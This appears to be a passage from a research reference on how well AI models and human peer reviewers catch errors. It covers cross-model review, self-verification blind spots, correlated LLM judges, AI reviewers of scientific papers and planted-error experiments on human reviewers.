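|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4, text only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude, fresh session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
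| Claude, same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with request | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with request | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude, fresh session, with request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude, same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Song compared each condition with Claude reviewing in a fresh session, given only the text. The only statistically significant difference was that a second review in the same session did worse. With only 30 texts, the test could easily have missed real differences, so the other results do not show that the reviewers are equally good. The first version of Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), reported that a fresh session also beat a single review in the same session, but the corrected version finds no significant difference.

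The clearest benefit came from combining reviews. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude, a significant difference. But this may be because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer. On the 29 texts where the comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, not a significant difference.

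The mixed pair still missed more errors than independent reviewers would have. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, so if their misses were independent, both models would have missed about 54 of the same errors. They actually had 65 misses in common, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found only two of those. The models may share a blind spot, but some errors may also be hard for any reviewer, and the matching program may have failed to recognise some correct comments.

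Reviews from two fresh Claude sessions overlapped more than reviews from Claude and another model. Of the errors that at least one of two Claude sessions found, both found 52% on average, compared with 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Different models therefore seem to find somewhat different errors, but overlap also falls when one reviewer finds more than the other. If one finds 30 errors and the other 60, the overlap cannot exceed 50%. Starting a fresh session did not lower the overlap in this way, as Claude's same-session and fresh-session reviews overlapped by 60%.

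A different model also raises its own false alarms. Song attributed 187 of the other models' 1,995 false alarms, or 9.4%, to gaps or biases in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of those 187, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist, perhaps because it was missing from the reviewer's training data. Song identified these cases by keyword and did not check the classification.

There are other reasons for caution. Song is the sole author, and the records for Claude's reviews contain no raw output. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. The comparison of pairs comes from the first run, in which 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews were in English. The matching program looked for Korean keywords, so Claude may have received too little credit.

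A more basic limit of the design is that Claude planted the errors deliberately and wrote a description of each. The experiment can still compare reviewers, but it cannot show whether Claude overlooks mistakes it makes by accident. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on code for computer chips, artificial errors hid the reviewers' misses, and faults in the simulations used as the answer key created an apparent blind spot.

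### Checking one's own mistakes

A better test uses mistakes that models make unprompted, and has every model judge both its own mistakes and those of every other model. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verification Mirage* with six small models that answer questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers when they checked their own work. In the main comparison, each model judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh session, with nothing to identify which model had written them.

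The analysis adjusted for how readily each verifier accepts answers and how convincing each model's mistakes are to verifiers in general. All six verifiers were still more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a verifier accepts 60% of similar mistakes by other models, it would accept 78% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32 and 93% at 8.53.

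The ratio is much better evidence of shared blind spots than a count of common misses, because an error that is hard for everyone does not raise it. It does not explain why models accept their own mistakes. A model might misread the image the same way twice, or it might find an answer convincing because the answer resembles what the model would write. The researchers had each model answer again without seeing its first answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the mistake or was compatible with it. Most of these mistakes therefore don't depend on seeing the earlier answer, so hiding it is a weak remedy.

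A narrower check worked better. When the first answer and a new one disagreed, the model turned the disagreement into one question about the image, such as whether a mark is on the left or the right. A fresh session answered that question without seeing either answer, and the result determined whether to keep the first answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the verifiers had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. When models revised their answers using their own verdicts without such a check, only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers had become correct after five rounds, depending on the dataset.

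Medical images are an unusually hard case. The same paper reports that verifiers accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general tests than on medical images. But Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar pattern with 37 language models on mathematics, logic and factual questions. They measured how much a verifier increases the percentage of returned answers that are correct. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts all its correct answers and half of its wrong ones, 75% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 15 percentage points.

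Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from verifiers in other model families. The more closely two models' solutions resembled each other, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Lu and colleagues also suggest that strong models gain little from self-checks because they already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer mistakes for a separate check to find. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

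In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 116 programming-contest problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions, then reviewed its own and the other's. The reviewer could not run code and had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Final programs that worked | Failures fixed | Working programs broken |
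|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | | |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | | |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failures, so most of them were not lasting blind spots. Claude and GPT-5.5 each fixed three of Claude's ten failures, but GPT-5.5 broke ten more working programs. Ten failures are too few to establish whether a different model fixes more errors, and requiring the reviewer to return a program may have encouraged needless rewriting. The experiment also didn't test having the original model try the problem again without a review, so it can't separate the benefit of review from the benefit of a second attempt.

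For a team that has both models, pairing them brought no advantage on these problems. Claude alone was slightly more accurate than Claude reviewing GPT-5.5's work and cost about half as much.

### Stronger generators make less obvious mistakes

The base-rate calculation at the start of this reference assumed that a critic catches the same share of faulty answers when the generator improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that the share falls. They tested 15 models, mostly open ones, as both generators and verifiers on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. To make the comparison fair, they measured detection only on problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once.

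On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Both Qwen models come from Alibaba, so their similarity may explain part of the drop, but nearly all the models tested as verifiers caught a smaller share of the errors made by stronger generators. In the study, weak generators more often contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes. A strong generator may overlook a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, so each later step looks sound.

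A better generator is less of an improvement than it first appears if the verifier catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one generator produces 100 faulty answers in 1,000 and a better one produces 20. If the verifier catches 68% of the faulty answers from each, it misses 32 from the first and about six from the second. If it catches only 17% of the better generator's faulty answers, it misses about 17 of them.

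With strong generators, using GPT-4o as the verifier improved the results little more than using the weaker Qwen2.5-7B, because both missed most of the errors. Verifiers also tended to solve each problem themselves and compare answers, which caused false alarms when their own solutions were wrong. On hard problems, the verifier's own solution contained an error in 39.1% of mistaken rejections.

These results show that stronger generators' errors are harder to detect, but they don't show that the verifier and generator fail for the same reason. The models tested are also well behind current ones, so a current verifier would probably catch many of the errors GPT-4o missed, though current generators may make subtler ones.

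### Judges that repeat one another's mistakes

Developers also use language models as judges that score an answer against a list of criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three such judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict without an explanation. The test used 5,003 answer-criterion pairs, all with human labels.

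On the errors where Jev was most confident, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For a second model of Jev's kind, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated the errors. A system that passed Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of the cheaper language models was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

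In this study, an "error" means a disagreement with the human label. On criteria with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with people, and on six of the seven sets of these criteria, Jev and the language models all gave lower average ratings than people did. Some of the shared errors may therefore come from the judges reading the scale more strictly, or from mistakes in the human labels. Either way, the results show that agreement among judges is weak evidence that people would give the same verdict.

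Two other studies estimate how many independent judges would provide as much information as a panel. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

Large panels add little because their judges' errors are correlated. By a standard formula, n judges with an average error correlation of ρ are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, which never exceeds 1/ρ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an average error correlation of 0.24 between different models, which would limit a panel of any size to about four independent judges. Two copies of a model that differed only in their training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, for a limit of just under three.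 Using different models therefore helps, but a large panel still provides much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

### What a weaker critic can add

A critic can be less capable than the generator and still be useful if it catches different errors. In the example at the start of this section, a second reviewer who shared half of the first one's misses reduced the errors that got through from 20% to 11.1%. A weaker reviewer who catches only half of all errors would reduce them to 10% if its misses were independent of the first reviewer's. That independence is hard to achieve, because weaker models often miss the same errors as stronger ones, plus others.

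*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tests a way of checking one model's answer with another that takes very little compute. The second model processes the first model's answer, and the system measures how improbable each word is according to the second model. In one example, Llama-3-8B confidently but wrongly states that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability.

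On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this measure ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for chance. A larger gap in ability between the two models made no clear difference on this test, and a second model of the same size from another family could be enough. But the measure does not show what is wrong with an answer, and it does not flag errors that both models share.

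Written critiques can also come from weaker models. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weak model criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it. Critiques from a version of Phi-4 with 3.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) raised the 14-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 61.6% to 72.1% at following detailed instructions and from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions. On 60 contest mathematics problems, critiques from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved 24 by itself, raised Qwen3-8B's score from 43 to 45.

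The paper also reports larger gains when a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct. By this measure, the share of science questions solved rose from 83.8% to 90.4%. More varied answers can by themselves raise this score, since each question has four options and 16 random guesses would almost always include the right one.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the critic's observations, because it didn't test the strong model criticising its own answer or revising it without a critique. The researchers did reuse the worst critiques, choosing ones that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one where possible. Even with these critiques, Phi-4 scored 88.0% on following instructions with 16 attempts, compared with 77.8% with no critiques, so much of the gain on that task may come from a second look at the instructions. On the science questions,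 the worst critiques removed the benefit entirely.

Jin, Li and colleagues then trained the strong model on critiques from the weak model so that it would no longer need a critic, and its performance rose over successive rounds. They kept a critique for training only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. This filter protects the model from misleading advice, but it requires knowing which answers are correct, and the method is meant for tasks where a weak supervisor cannot judge that.

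## AI reviewers of scientific papers

No test suite or answer key can settle whether a scientific paper is right, so an AI reviewer has to read it much as a referee does. Conferences want help because they have too many papers to review. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports about 33,000 submissions to three large AI conferences in 2024 and 45,000 in 2025, and estimates 74,000 for 2026.

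### Errors planted to break a paper's claims

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, tested whether language models can find a serious error in a full paper. They took 623 papers that ICML, a machine-learning conference, had accepted in 2025, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each damage them in several steps:

1. The model lists the paper's main claims.
2. For each claim, it rewrites one or more passages so that the claim no longer holds, while keeping the paper plausible to a casual reader.
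3. A fresh session of the same model removes errors that are invalid or look too easy.
4. Another fresh session, told that the paper contains a broken claim, searches for the error. If it succeeds, the researchers discard that error.

The team kept one error per paper from each model and used only papers that still compiled. This left 713 paper-error pairs, 448 from Gemini and 265 from GPT-5.

One of the papers is about reviewers who collude to review one another's work. Reviewers bid for papers, and the conference assigns each paper using a score that combines the bid with how well the reviewer's expertise matches the paper. The original score is half the match, doubled if the reviewer bids. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid only adds 0.1. If a colluder with a match of 0.52 bids for a paper and an honest reviewer with a match of 0.8 does not, the colluder wins by 0.52 to 0.40 under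 the original formula but loses by 0.36 to 0.40 under the altered one. The paper's claim that colluders can get up to 30% of the papers they want therefore no longer follows from its method.

The model under test reads the PDF and returns up to ten passages, with the most serious problem first. It succeeds if any of them matches a passage in the answer key, which includes the altered text and other passages that the error affects. Two passages match if they share enough wording or if another model judges that they match. The model under test doesn't have to explain the error to get credit. For example, Grok 4 got credit on the collusion paper because the sixth of its seven passages quoted the altered formula, even though the judging model had rejected the match.

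GPT-5 did best, with 39.1%, followed by DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 with 35.2%. The other three models scored between 20% and 23%. These figures are low partly because the fourth step removed errors that a model had already found, so the benchmark contains only errors that had escaped one search. At that step, GPT-5 found 726 of its own 1,358 remaining errors, or 53%, and Gemini found 47% of its own. Some of the benchmark's errors may not be real errors, since people who manually checked 59 from each model accepted 53 of Gemini's and 57 of GPT-5's.

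### What ten guesses cost the reader

GPT-5 used an average of about 8.5 of its ten guesses. A reader who checks only the first few passages finds fewer errors but wastes less time on each one:

| Passages checked per paper | Planted errors found per 100 papers | Passages checked per error found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 11 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 16 |
| 6 | 30.0 | 20 |
| Up to 10 (8.5 on average) | 39.1 | 22 |

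Counting all ten guesses, precision is about 5%, assuming each success comes from one passage and no other passage contains a real error. True precision may be higher, because several passages can point to the same planted error and even accepted papers have mistakes of their own.

But every paper in *FLAWS* has a planted error. If only one submission in ten had an error this serious, and GPT-5 listed as many passages for the sound papers, a reader would have to check almost 220 passages for each serious error found. That would take about 18 hours at five minutes per passage.

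An author might still think it worthwhile to spend about 45 minutes checking 8.5 passages for a 4% chance of catching a fatal error before anyone else sees it. A referee would need at least as long, and would know the paper less well and have less to gain.

### Errors that authors have admitted

Models wrote the errors in *FLAWS*, and people may make different ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors in 83 recent papers across ten fields. The papers' authors had acknowledged every error, 59 with a correction and 32 with a retraction.

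The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. A report counted as correct only if it gave the right location and described the same problem as a listed error. Every other report counted as a false alarm. This scoring would understate precision if the models had found real errors missing from the list, but Son and colleagues concluded from case studies that this was very unlikely.

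Running o3 four times raised the share of errors found from 18.4% to 37.8%. If o3 had an 18.4% chance of finding each error in each run, it would have found 56% in four runs, so some errors must be much harder for it than others. In four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the mathematical errors but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1, which was much worse at mathematics, found 44.4% of the duplicated figures.

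Newer models are better at finding mathematical errors. Jayaram and colleagues tested Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) on 29 mathematical errors from SPOT. PAT divides a paper into overlapping parts, spends more computation on the difficult ones, and merges the results into one report. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%), while PAT found 26 (89.7%) using the same model. In one paper, the single call accepted a false claim about certain linear maps, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

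Google presents these results beside SPOT's earlier best of 21.1%, but that number is o3's recall on all kinds of error, including the duplicated figures. Google's scoring was also more lenient, since it accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. The notices describing these errors are public, so they could have been in Gemini's training data or turned up in PAT's web searches. Jayaram and colleagues also don't report how many false alarms PAT raised to find the 26 errors, which is a larger gap in the evidence because it leaves PAT's precision unknown.

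Running a model many times is a poor way to find an error that it usually misses. Suppose each run reports ten issues and has a 10% chance of finding the critical error. After ten runs, someone has to sort through about 100 issues, of which on average only one identifies the critical error. If the runs are independent, there is a 35% chance that no run found it.

An earlier version of PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions before the deadlines of ICML and STOC, a conference on the theory of computing. Only the authors saw the reports. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35.4% said PAT had found a theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix, as did 11.6% of the 124 STOC authors who answered. One author said PAT had found "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months".

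More than 90% of responding authors at each conference said they would use the tool again, even though only 64.8% at ICML and 55.8% at STOC found its feedback mostly or entirely factual. They often complained that it called correct proofs wrong.

### Preference and detection at AAAI-26

The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence added AI reviews to its official review process for 2026. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. Generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper.

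GPT-5 read each paper as a PDF and as converted text, because it misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF. It worked through five stages:

- the problem and the main argument
- the presentation
- the experiments
- the correctness of the mathematics and algorithms
- the significance of the work compared with earlier papers

The system could run code in the third and fourth stages and search the web in the fifth. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it.

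Authors and programme committee members could then rate AI and human reviews by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The organisers received 5,834 responses. AI reviews scored better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their largest lead was 0.67 points, for accurately identifying technical errors. They also led by 0.61 on raising points the respondent had not considered and by 0.48 on thoroughness. They scored worse on the other three, which were overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

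The size of these gaps is uncertain because the mix of raters differed between the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors gave every review 0 and committee members gave every review 1, the AI reviews would average 0.37 higher even though nobody preferred them. This difference in raters cannot explain the whole result, because authors and committee members each favoured the AI reviews, authors more strongly. Participation was also voluntary, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

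In written comments, respondents said the AI reviews misread some equations and tables despite the converted text, gave trivial and serious problems similar weight, and were too long. They most often complained that the reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Among committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

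Biswas and colleagues couldn't measure missed errors by surveying reactions, so they also ran a test called SPECS, in which GPT-5.4 planted 783 errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the full review system with a single prompt asking for a review.

| Type of error | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Main argument | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.6% |
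| Experiments | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The extra stages helped, but the system lost some findings when it combined them into one review. The stage devoted to significance caught 53.2% of significance errors, but the final review mentioned only 44.8% of them.

These rates are higher than GPT-5's 39.1% in *FLAWS*, even though a review here had to identify the specific error and not just quote the right passage. This is probably partly because nobody had removed the errors that a model could easily find. Many of the planted errors were also minor. Two people checked a sample of 35 and agreed that only 22 were valid errors that a reviewer should report. They called nine too minor to mention and disagreed about the other four. The 63.9% therefore includes some credit for nitpicks, which survey respondents complained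 about.

Neither part of the study shows that the AI reviews caught more errors than the human ones. The survey compared opinions of the two, while the test with planted errors had no human reviewers and did not count false alarms.

### Feedback on reviews at ICLR 2025

ICLR, another machine-learning conference, used AI to improve human reviews rather than to write additional ones. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) report a trial covering 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* They randomly assigned the papers to three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would receive AI feedback.

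A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could privately send reviewers suggestions about an hour after they posted a review. It looked for vague criticism, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Two models proposed suggestions, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or trivial ones, and a fifth formatted the rest. The suggestions then had to pass four automatic checks.

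Of the 18,946 reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect, because the system sent nothing to 2,692 reviewers whose reviews it rated good enough, and feedback on another 829 reviews failed the checks. If these reviewers revised at the control group's rate, about 24% of everyone selected for feedback revised their reviews, which is still a large increase over the control group.

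The revised reviews also seemed better. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 comparisons. But Thakkar and colleagues had chosen reviews whose reviewers adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result doesn't cover all revisions.

The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that is not statistically significant. With groups of roughly 7,700 and 3,850 papers, the margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points either way, so the true increase could be as large as about three points. Feedback could also have changed which papers were accepted without changing the rate, for example if better reviews led the conference to replace 100 weaker papers with 100 stronger ones.

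In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, ICLR's organisers say their trial of AI feedback for reviewers was meant to improve discussion between authors and reviewers, not to supply arguments for or against a paper. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the reviewer had been selected for feedback, a small gain on that measure. The trial did not test whether AI helps reviewers find errors in papers. The system was not supposed to add new criticisms, and it rarely corrected a reviewer's misunderstanding because it had to be certain and quote the paper as proof.

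### Checklists in medicine

AI reviewers can check a paper against a checklist instead of searching openly for errors. Medical journals often require reports of randomised trials to follow CONSORT, a checklist of details to report, such as how many patients dropped out and why. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026) had three models score the same 20 published trials on the checklist's 37 items.

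| Model | Average compliance | Trials scoring at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 80.8% | 5 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4% | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.7% | 0 of 20 |

A journal that required a score of 90% would have passed a quarter of these trials using one model and none using the other two. The models almost always agreed on whether a paper gave its background and objectives. They disagreed most on whether it explained why the trial had ended, how similar the treatments looked to patients, and how many participants the trial had lost. Some of these items don't apply to every trial, and the instructions gave inapplicable items zero points, so some of the disagreement may have been about whether an item applied. Tsybulnik and colleagues had no human scores for comparison, so the results don't show which model was most accurate.

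*Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026) compares specialists with four models on a questionnaire about 24 papers on a possible link between a virus and breast cancer. On questions with fixed answers, adding GPT-5's responses to those of three experts did not significantly change how well the group agreed. The Gemini models too readily accepted that a paper met the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. All the models were weaker at judging methods and detecting contradictions within a paper, which are skills needed to find errors.

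### When an AI reviewer finds nothing

An AI reviewer that has been told to look for problems seldom returns an empty list. "Finding nothing" usually means that someone checked its objections and none held up. If a paper had a chance p of containing a serious error before the review, and the reviewer's recall is r, the chance that it still has one is

p(1 − r)/(1 − pr)

This assumes that the person checking never dismisses a true objection. The table uses three of the recall figures above:

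| Recall | If 20% of papers have a serious error | If 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| 39%, GPT-5 in *FLAWS* | 13% | 3.1% |
| 55%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on SPOT mathematics | 10% | 2.3% |
| 90%, PAT on SPOT mathematics | 2.5% | 0.5% |

If a tool is as good as PAT appeared to be in Google's small test, an author whose proofs pass it has good reason to be more confident in them. Passing is much weaker evidence that the rest of the paper is correct. Son and colleagues' benchmark excluded errors that a reader could detect only with outside data or code, and Xi, Rao and colleagues asked for errors visible in the text for theirs. Neither benchmark measures how often a model would notice invented data that look consistent, or a bug in the program that produced the results.

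An editor can infer less from a clean report than an author can. If the authors have already run the tool and fixed everything it found, the remaining errors are mostly ones it tends to miss, so running it again adds little. Jayaram and colleagues warn that these fixes can also make a weak paper look stronger, which makes it harder for referees to recognise as weak. An editor would learn more by asking which tool the authors used, running a different one, and having referees concentrate on the data, the methods and the importance of the result.

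## Human peer reviewers and planted errors

Medical journals have measured how many errors human reviewers catch by inserting errors into a paper, sending it to their usual reviewers and counting how many each review mentions. Most reviewers reported between a quarter and a third of the serious ones. In other experiments, researchers changed a paper's results but not its methods, and reviewers judged the same methods differently. The AAAI-26 trial did not measure how many errors human reviewers catch.

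### How many errors reviewers report

In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt and colleagues (1998) gave the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal a paper on a fictitious drug trial, with ten major and 13 minor errors planted in it. The 203 respondents reported about a third of the major errors on average. According to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of the respondents did not realise that the paper's results did not support its conclusions.

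Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the BMJ, a British medical journal, had accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers and received 221 reports, which mentioned two of the weaknesses on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% of the reviewers found none.

The largest of these experiments used three published papers, each about a randomised trial of a way to organise clinical work. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) describe adding nine major and five minor errors to each paper and testing 607 BMJ reviewers on them. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and about three in the third. They were no better at finding the minor errors, averaging between 0.85 and 1.09 out of five (Houghton, 2022, *Keep calm and carry on*).

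| Experiment | Reviews | Major errors planted | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency-medicine journal, 1998 | 203 | 10 | About a third |
| BMJ, 1998 | 221 | 8 | 25% |
| BMJ, three papers, 2008 | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 | 29% to 34% |

Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If each reviewer finds 30% of the errors and their misses are independent, two together find 51% and three find 66%, but reviewers probably tend to miss the same errors, which would make the true figures lower. In all three BMJ papers, the error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation. A trial should assign patients to treatments by chance so that the groups are alike at the start, and a biased method makes the comparison unfair. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors concerning the study's context.

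These figures are close to GPT-5's 39.1% in *FLAWS*, but the planted errors were so different that the comparison means little. Neither BMJ team counted false alarms, so their experiments measure the reviewers' recall but not their precision.

### Reviewers who stop when they have seen enough

If reviewers don't report every error they notice, a count of reported errors understates what they noticed. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, reviewed the BMJ's paper with eight weaknesses without knowing it was part of an experiment. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls telling the editors that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listing three, and offering to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list, which they never requested. She suspects that many other reviewers also chose to "hole the paper below the waterline" and return to their own work.

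Some guidance also recommends this. Del Mar and Hoffmann (2015), in *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, advise reviewers who find a flaw that no revision could repair to describe it, say that they have not reviewed the rest, and stop. They also cite a survey in which reviewers of trials considered it most important to assess the risk of bias and check that the conclusions matched the results. Editors ranked these tasks much lower. They mainly wanted to know whether the reviewer recommended publication and whether the topic was important. One fatal flaw is enough to recommend against publication, so an editor gains little from a list of the other eight errors.

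But early stopping cannot explain the whole shortfall. If it did, the reviewers who recommended rejection would have reported the fewest errors, whereas Schroter and colleagues found that they reported more than the other reviewers. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper mentioned the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. The papers were so poor that rejection was the right recommendation, and a reviewer who wanted a paper revised had good reason to mention a fault that undermined the whole trial.

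The artificial setting could have affected the results in either direction. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the same experiment, notes that the reviewers knew the papers were part of a study and were not paid. Some searched the literature, discovered that a paper was an altered version of a published one, and then either assumed that it must be good or looked harder for errors. In the 1998 BMJ experiment, one of the five groups did not know about the study, and the researchers found no significant differences between groups in the number of weaknesses reported.

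Errors that nobody planted also get past reviewers. Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, cite a finding that 18% of statistical results in psychology journals were reported incorrectly. Many errors therefore survive review even when a reader could detect them from the reported numbers. The reviewers' recall can't be calculated from this figure, because nobody knows how many such errors they caught before publication.

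### The same methods with different results

In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Michael Mahoney tested whether reviewers judge a study by its results. He sent a manuscript to 75 reviewers for a journal of behavioural psychology, a field that made heavy use of rewards. The manuscript described an experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity later reduces their interest in it. The procedure was the same in every copy, but the results were positive, negative, mixed or left out.

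The reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their theoretical outlook, and rated the same methods lower in those manuscripts. Reviewers of the same version also agreed poorly with one another. The manuscript contained an accidental inconsistency, which reviewers pointed out more often when the results contradicted their outlook.

For *Testing for the presence of positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), Emerson, Warme and colleagues planted errors in a report on a fabricated trial, which they wrote in two versions. In the positive version, the trial found a difference between the treatments, and in the other it found none. The European Association of Science Editors' summary, *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), notes that the versions differed only in how they described the main finding. The team randomly assigned one version to each of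 238 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals, and 210 returned reviews.

| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average score for the methods | 8.24 | 7.53 |
| Average number of planted errors found | 0.41 | 0.85 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Reviewers of the no-difference version found about twice as many errors, but still averaged fewer than one planted error each. They were also about seven times as likely not to recommend publication.

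Reviewers of similar ability, reading almost the same text, found twice as many errors in the version with disappointing results as in the other. Measured recall therefore depends partly on what the test papers conclude. A journal that tested its reviewers only on papers with disappointing results would overestimate how many errors they catch in other papers.

### Three possible explanations

Reviewers who believe in a treatment may excuse a flaw in a trial that supports it. Reviewers may also put in less effort once a paper looks sound, whatever they believe about the treatment. Or they may correctly reason that a surprising result is more likely to come from a faulty study.

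A reviewer's prior expectation can justify a large difference in scrutiny. Suppose 30% of trials have a serious flaw. A sound trial gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a flawed one is equally likely to give either answer. For a reviewer who is 80% sure that the treatment works, a positive trial has a 22% chance of being flawed and a negative one has a 45% chance. If time is limited, the reviewer can reasonably search the negative trial harder. If the reviewer has no expectation either way, both chances are 30% and the two trials deserve the same scrutiny.

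Emerson and colleagues' experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. If reviewers expected the treatment to work, each explanation predicts more recommendations, higher methods scores and fewer reported errors for the positive version. The result also doesn't show that reviewers overlooked more errors in that version, because they may have noticed some and decided they were too minor to report when the paper was otherwise good.

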